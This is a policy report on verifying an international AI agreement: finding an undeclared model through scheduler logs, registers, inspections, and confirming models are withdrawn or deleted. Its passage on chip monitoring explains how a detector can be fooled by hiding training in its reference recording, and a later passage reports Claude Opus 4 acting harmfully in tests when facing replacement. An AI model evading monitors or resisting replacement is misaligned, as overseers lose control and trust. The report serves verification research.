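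Meanwhile the verifier compares the filing with records that Larkfield has had to preserve since the first day of talks. It gets the cloud bills from the cloud company, so that Larkfield can't edit them. The most useful record is the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. It lists tens of thousands of jobs, but only 31 used more than 10²³ FLOP. Thirty of them match the declared models, some of which needed several jobs. The other ran for 19 days on 8,000 H100s under the name "heron", and would have performed

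8,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 19 × 86,400 ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is five times the agreement's threshold.

The verifier doesn't mention this until the correction period ends. If it asked about it at once, Larkfield would learn what the verifier could see, and a dishonest company would then correct only that. The drawback of waiting is that Larkfield can go on using an unregistered model for several more weeks. If the verifier had evidence of immediate danger, it should ask straight away, even though that would reveal what it can see.

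On day 91 the verifier freezes Larkfield's storage records and asks which entry covers the job. Larkfield admits that none does, and explains that the team abandoned the run after training became unstable and the team's leader then left the company. The staff who prepared the declaration had worked from a catalogue of models, and nobody had added this one.

The verifier checks each part of this story. The storage log shows that the run saved 19 daily checkpoints and that an automatic rule deleted 18 of them before talks began. The last checkpoint still exists, and the cloud company's bill lists a second copy in another region. Inspectors interview three engineers separately, and all three confirm that the training was unstable. One also mentions a tool that 40 colleagues use to review code. The tool runs on a model that the team made by training the last checkpoint for another six hours.

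The scheduler log had also recorded that job, but the verifier's search for large jobs skipped it because six hours on 8,000 chips comes to about 7 × 10²² FLOP. The second model still belongs on the register because its total computation includes the computation used to produce the first.

Because only one checkpoint is left, the verifier can't repeat any of the original run. It can repeat the six-hour job in two days on 1,000 chips, and the result confirms that the second model came from the first. The amended register lists 14 models and 102 copies.

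| Field | Entry 13 | Entry 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal name | heron | heron-review |
| Parent | None | Entry 13 |
| Computation, including ancestors | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Copies | 2 | 3 |
| Custodian | Head of storage | Head of software tools |
| First evidence | Scheduler log | Interview |
| Status | On hold until screened | On hold until screened |

Larkfield's explanation was true but incomplete. It probably made an honest mistake, since the missing models weren't its best and it had kept the records that exposed them. It still pays a penalty, because it made the correction only after the verifier asked. The penalty should be well below the one for concealment, or the next company will be tempted to make up a more convincing explanation.

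To find other omissions with the same cause, the verifier also has to search the scheduler log for every job, however small, that started from a registered model. This search might turn up dozens more derivatives, most of them harmless. It wouldn't find a model that Larkfield had trained on chips rented in another company's name, unless the cloud company or an informant revealed the connection.

### Updates and inspections

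New models should be easier to track than old ones, because their entries begin with a notice before training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that a developer could avoid the check by renting chips in another jurisdiction. Engineers may make dozens of small derivatives in a week, and asking permission for each would halt ordinary work. A better rule would have the developer's storage software hash each new model file automatically and send the day's additions to the register. Every few months the verifier would compare the register with the scheduler and storage logs again.

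The agreement should state in advance what justifies an inspection. Grounds might include a training job that the developer hasn't explained within two days of being asked, an unlisted model running on a monitored chip, or a credible report from an employee. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That would protect companies from searches without specific grounds, but the judge would have to decide within hours because model weights are easy to move.

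Scher also recommends paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On those terms, an engineer whose report of a hidden model led to a $50 million fine would receive $5 million to $15 million. Large rewards could tempt staff to keep quiet during the correction period and report the omission afterwards. The verifier could discourage this by refusing to pay anyone who knew about an omission and didn't raise it while it could be corrected without penalty.

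### Who should be the verifier

Companies could start soonest, because they already have the expertise. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's models, but the plan covered only public models and didn't go ahead. Two companies that inspect each other also share an interest in being lenient. They could hire an auditor instead, but the auditor would depend on them for its fees. Neither arrangement could force a cloud company to hand over its billing records or make a third developer take part.

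A national verifier could do both if the law gave it the power, but it would need far more money than the United States now spends. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* gives the annual budget of the main American testing centre as $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers only one. IFP, an American think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the American centre. If a chip-hour costs $2, repeating eight hours of a run on 100,000 chips costs $1.6 million. Doing that for 20 frontier models would cost $32 million, more than twice the centre's present budget.

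China has the opposite problem, according to Delo. Its government has wide powers over technology companies, but it divides those powers among several agencies, some of which lack technical skills. Many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. Even if both countries fixed these weaknesses, neither would accept the other's word about its own companies.

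An international verifier could inspect AI developers directly or examine the national regulator's work, which Harack and colleagues call direct and indirect verification. Direct verification gives better information but protects fewer secrets. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body under a council that would initially consist of the United States and China.

Current diplomacy is far from either. The AI dialogue that the two countries agreed to in September has no verification or enforcement mechanism, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Their emergency channel for AI incidents still wasn't operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings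 Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The United States and its allies could start a register by themselves. The ten countries in the supply chain accord have already promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. But a register without China couldn't address the main American objection to a pause, which is that China would carry on.

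A mixture of national and joint verification may be the most workable arrangement. Each country's verifier would collect the filings and compare the records at home, with inspectors from the other country present. These inspectors would choose which training jobs to question and which sites to visit, but would see only the records needed to settle those questions. A government that wanted to protect its leading company would then have to falsify the logs without knowing which parts the inspectors would pick. A small joint office would hold the sealed hashes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification can concentrate power and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so the office shouldn't be able to shut down a model on one government's orders.

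The two countries could test much of this before agreeing to pause anything. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals. With a company's permission, a joint team could take its old logs, remove some models from its declaration, and see how many of those models inspectors from each country found. Nobody has published results from such a test, so any figure for how complete a joint register would be is still a guess.

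## Confirming that a listed model is out of use or deleted

Suppose screening shows that heron-review, the code-review model Larkfield had left off its list, is above the agreed level. The agreement could let Larkfield switch the model off and keep its files, require it to put them in sealed custody, or require it to delete them.

| End state | What the verifier can check | How someone could reverse it |
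|---|---|---|
| Switched off, kept by the developer | Requests fail, and monitored chips don't run the model | The developer reloads the files, perhaps within an hour |
| Sealed custody | The store's seals, the encrypted file's hash, and who holds the key | Enough keyholders agree, or someone has kept an unencrypted copy |
| Deleted | Records of the drives that inspectors saw wiped or destroyed | The developer trains the model again, or someone has kept a copy |

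Even deletion may be easy to reverse. Larkfield made heron-review by training its parent, heron, for six hours, so if it deletes only heron-review it can have a nearly identical model the next day. If it deletes both, it has to repeat the 19-day run, which at $2 a chip-hour would cost

8,000 × 24 × 19 × $2 ≈ $7.3 million

The verifier should therefore decide what happens to a model and its ancestors together. None of the three end states is possible for a model with open weights, because anyone may have a copy.

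### Switched off but kept

As with OpenAI's GPT-4, a "retired" label doesn't show that a model is out of use. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list for customers, "retired" means that requests to the model fail. But Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after retiring it on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

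A switch-off can also be temporary. The US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, but by late November Anthropic listed the model as active again. A halt to new releases, such as the one Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, does not by itself take any existing model out of use.

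To confirm that nobody is running a withdrawn model, the verifier has to monitor the chips that could run it. One approach is to check that they run only approved models. *TOPLOC* takes a compact hash of the numbers that arise inside a model as it writes an answer. Someone with the approved model can repeat the calculation and compare. In the inventors' tests the method caught every altered model without a false alarm. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a service that writes a billion tokens a day would produce

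10⁹/32 × 258 ≈ 8 gigabytes

of evidence. But this covers only the answers that the developer admits to producing.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to monitor a chip from outside. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program then flagged any current that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

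The check can also fail without warning. If the developer secretly trains a model while the verifier makes the reference recording, the program learns to accept training as normal. Adding a minute and a half of training to about 28 minutes of reference data was enough to make it miss one kind of hidden training. Kimpson looked only for training, using one small model, so his results don't show that the probe could distinguish a withdrawn model from a permitted one when both are answering prompts.

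Better evidence would have to come from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that chips could occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes chips that would block forbidden work, even at an undeclared site, but warns of major technical obstacles. Until such mechanisms are available, the surest check is to disconnect the chips from power and let inspectors see that they are off, but this also ends all their permitted uses.

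### Sealed custody with a split key

Under sealed custody, the developer no longer decides whether to restart the model. An inspector first recalculates the model file's hash to confirm that the file is the registered model. A computer that both sides have examined then encrypts the file with a random key, checks that the key decrypts it, and splits the key among several holders. Inspectors wipe or destroy the computer afterwards because it briefly held the whole key.

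Keys are usually split with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The computer picks a random slope, say 3, calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are 10, 2 and 5. Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0, where its value is 7. A holder who knows only the 10 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 10 would produce that share with some slope. Real keys have up to 78 digits, and the method uses a curve instead of a line when recovery should take more than two shares.

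The parties still have to choose how many shares are enough. Suppose that the developer, its government, a rival government, the verifier and a neutral country hold one share each, and that each has a 5% chance of losing it over ten years. If any three shares open the file, the chance of losing too many is about 0.1%. But the developer and its government would then need only one friend to reopen the model. Requiring four shares stops those three, and raises the risk of losing the model to

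1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 2.3%

Under that rule, any two holders could also make the model unrecoverable by destroying their shares. This gives the parties a simple way to delete the model later instead of keeping it in custody, but it also lets any two of them do so without asking the rest.

Inspectors can return every year to check the seals and the hash of the encrypted file, and ask the holders to show that they still have their shares of the key. These measures cover only the sealed file, so if an engineer kept an unencrypted copy, the split key doesn't prevent its use.

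### Erasing a drive

Ordinary deletion removes a file's entry from the drive's index but leaves the contents in place until something else overwrites them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-88 Revision 2, is the current American guidance on removing data more thoroughly, and it defines three levels. As Cyber Compliance Watch summarises them, "clear" protects against casual retrieval, "purge" protects against laboratory recovery, and "destroy" makes the drive unusable.

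Overwriting is the usual way to clear a drive. Software writes new data to every address it can reach, then reads some of them back. But a flash drive moves data around to spread wear and keeps spare cells that the computer can't address, so pieces of a model could survive in those cells. According to BitRaser, which sells erasure software, the new revision of NIST's guidelines warns about relying on clearing for modern drives. A stronger method for flash applies a voltage to all the memory blocks at once. The revision leaves most such details to other standards (NIST, 2025) but gives detailed guidance on destroying encryption keys.

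Erasing data by destroying the key works only if the owner encrypted everything before writing it to the drive. Once the owner erases the key, the data is unreadable. This is quick, and it is the only method here that can affect more than one device, because it disables every copy encrypted with the same key, including backups. But it is not enough if someone has copied the key or the unencrypted weights. The model can't normally run while encrypted, so every chip that ran it has held readable weights in its memory. In cloud storage, the cloud company usually does the encryption, so its customers have to trust it to destroy the key, as *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage via SGX and Blockchain* (2023) points out.

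Shredding or burning a drive gives an inspector the clearest evidence that its data is gone. The inspector should first use the model's hash to confirm that the drive holds the model, or the developer could shred an empty one. Large storage systems spread a file across many drives, which may hold other customers' data, so destroying them all could be expensive.

Blancco, another erasure company, says a certificate under the NIST guidance records each device's serial number and the method used. That suits an owner who wants to stop the drive's next holder from reading the data. Under a decommissioning agreement, the owner may be the one trying to keep the data, and even accurate certificates for the erased drives don't show whether a copy remains on another drive.

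### Making a device prove that it is empty

Proofs of secure erasure assume that the device's own reports may be false. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for the same data back. The device has nowhere else to store the random data, so it has to overwrite what was there. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that even this simple exchange works if nobody interferes. A 10-gigabit link could fill an H100's memory in 64 seconds.

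In other versions, the verifier sends only a short random number. The device uses it to calculate a table that fills its memory, and the verifier then asks for random entries. A device that kept its old data would have to recalculate the missing entries, and would answer too late.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven of these methods on three small devices of the kind found in household gadgets. With the best settings, the methods took between 1.3 and 31 seconds to erase 2 to 8 kilobytes. The trillion-parameter model described earlier is 250 million times larger than 8 kilobytes. One method guarantees full erasure and has a formal proof, but its running time grows with the square of the memory size, which rules it out for a model that large.

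A partial guarantee may be worthless for model weights. Three of the methods guaranteed erasure of 90% of the memory after 71 timed questions, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheat would pass. On a 30-terabyte drive, the other 10% would be 3 terabytes, enough to hold the 2-terabyte model. A 99% guarantee would leave 300 gigabytes, too little even for the 500-gigabyte compressed version. However, it would take hundreds of questions.

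All these methods fail if another machine can answer for the device. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem by timing the answers, so that help from another machine arrives too late if the connection is slow. In a data centre, that machine could be in the next rack on a very fast link, so inspectors would have to disconnect the device first. The methods were built to remove malware, and Gil-Pons and colleagues add that they don't aim to defeat forensic recovery.

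Even a perfect proof would show only that one device had no room for the model during the test. The developer could have copied the weights to another drive beforehand. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed a halt to dangerous AI development, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard one would be to enforce. He points out that training spreads copies across many chips, and that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. He would keep monitoring how the developer uses its chips after a deletion, but accepts that this might come too late.

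Inspectors can still make deletion much more credible. They should record every copy before anyone moves or alters it. Iraq did not keep such records of the weapons it destroyed in 1991. Inspectors can then destroy the encryption keys, shred the drives that held readable weights, cut the power to the chips, and keep watching for the model afterwards. As the earlier calculation showed, missing one copy in a hundred is enough to make the deletion fail.

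### Whether to delete at all

Deletion is meant to stop developers from keeping secret copies of a model and to stop the parties from taking back copies they surrendered honestly. It makes a real difference only to the second danger, because a developer that wants to cheat will keep a secret copy whether the agreement requires custody or deletion.

Parties might well want their sealed models back. A new government could withdraw from the agreement, as states have withdrawn from arms treaties, or the keyholders could give in to commercial pressure. A party with a sealed copy and enough key shares could have the trillion-parameter model running within hours. If it had deleted the model, it would need 35 days and 100,000 chips to train it again, and other parties would have a fair chance of noticing. Deleting the model would also leave no sealed copy to steal.

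The best argument for custody is that the weight comparisons described earlier require the original model, so the verifier will need it if a suspicious file turns up. One compromise would be to delete all but one layer, which couldn't answer a prompt but might still allow a comparison. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works on a model that someone has tried to disguise.

Deleting a model also destroys evidence. The unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack could matter in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because experts might want to rerun it to see why its agents behaved as they did. Logs would survive deletion, but experts couldn't use them to run new tests on the model. An agreement should at least delay deletion while a court or an accident investigator needs the model.

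Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives other reasons to keep weights. In November 2025, the company promised to preserve every model it has released publicly, and every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants researchers to be able to compare old models with new ones, and to be able to restore models that some users value. Preservation might also make models safer, because Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted harmfully in fictional tests when it faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

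Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories. Some critics think it doesn't go far enough. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that withdrawing a model from service is itself disrespectful, because older Claude models in particular express strong aversion to it. Sealed custody would be objectionable on that view too. The evidence is hard to interpret, since a model's statements about itself depend on its training and on how people ask. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with the interviews it conducts before retiring a model.

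Anthropic later qualified its promise. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows deletion in "extreme cases", such as when the law requires it. It also says that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. In late November 2026, Anthropic's list of retired models still repeated the commitment to long-term preservation.

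A law that ordered deletion would therefore fit the exception. A voluntary agreement among companies might not. Anthropic would have to decide whether the agreement counted as an extreme case and, if it didn't, break either the agreement or its commitment to preserve weights. A treaty could leave the same doubt until national law put it into effect. The plan to preserve weights after the company ceases to exist would also complicate verification, because any outside body storing the weights would hold copies that belong on the register.

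Sealed custody would avoid most of this conflict, since Anthropic promised only to preserve its models, not to keep them running. Anthropic would still have to give up sole control over when they return to use. The promise doesn't cover checkpoints or models that Anthropic neither released nor used much, so it could agree to delete those now.
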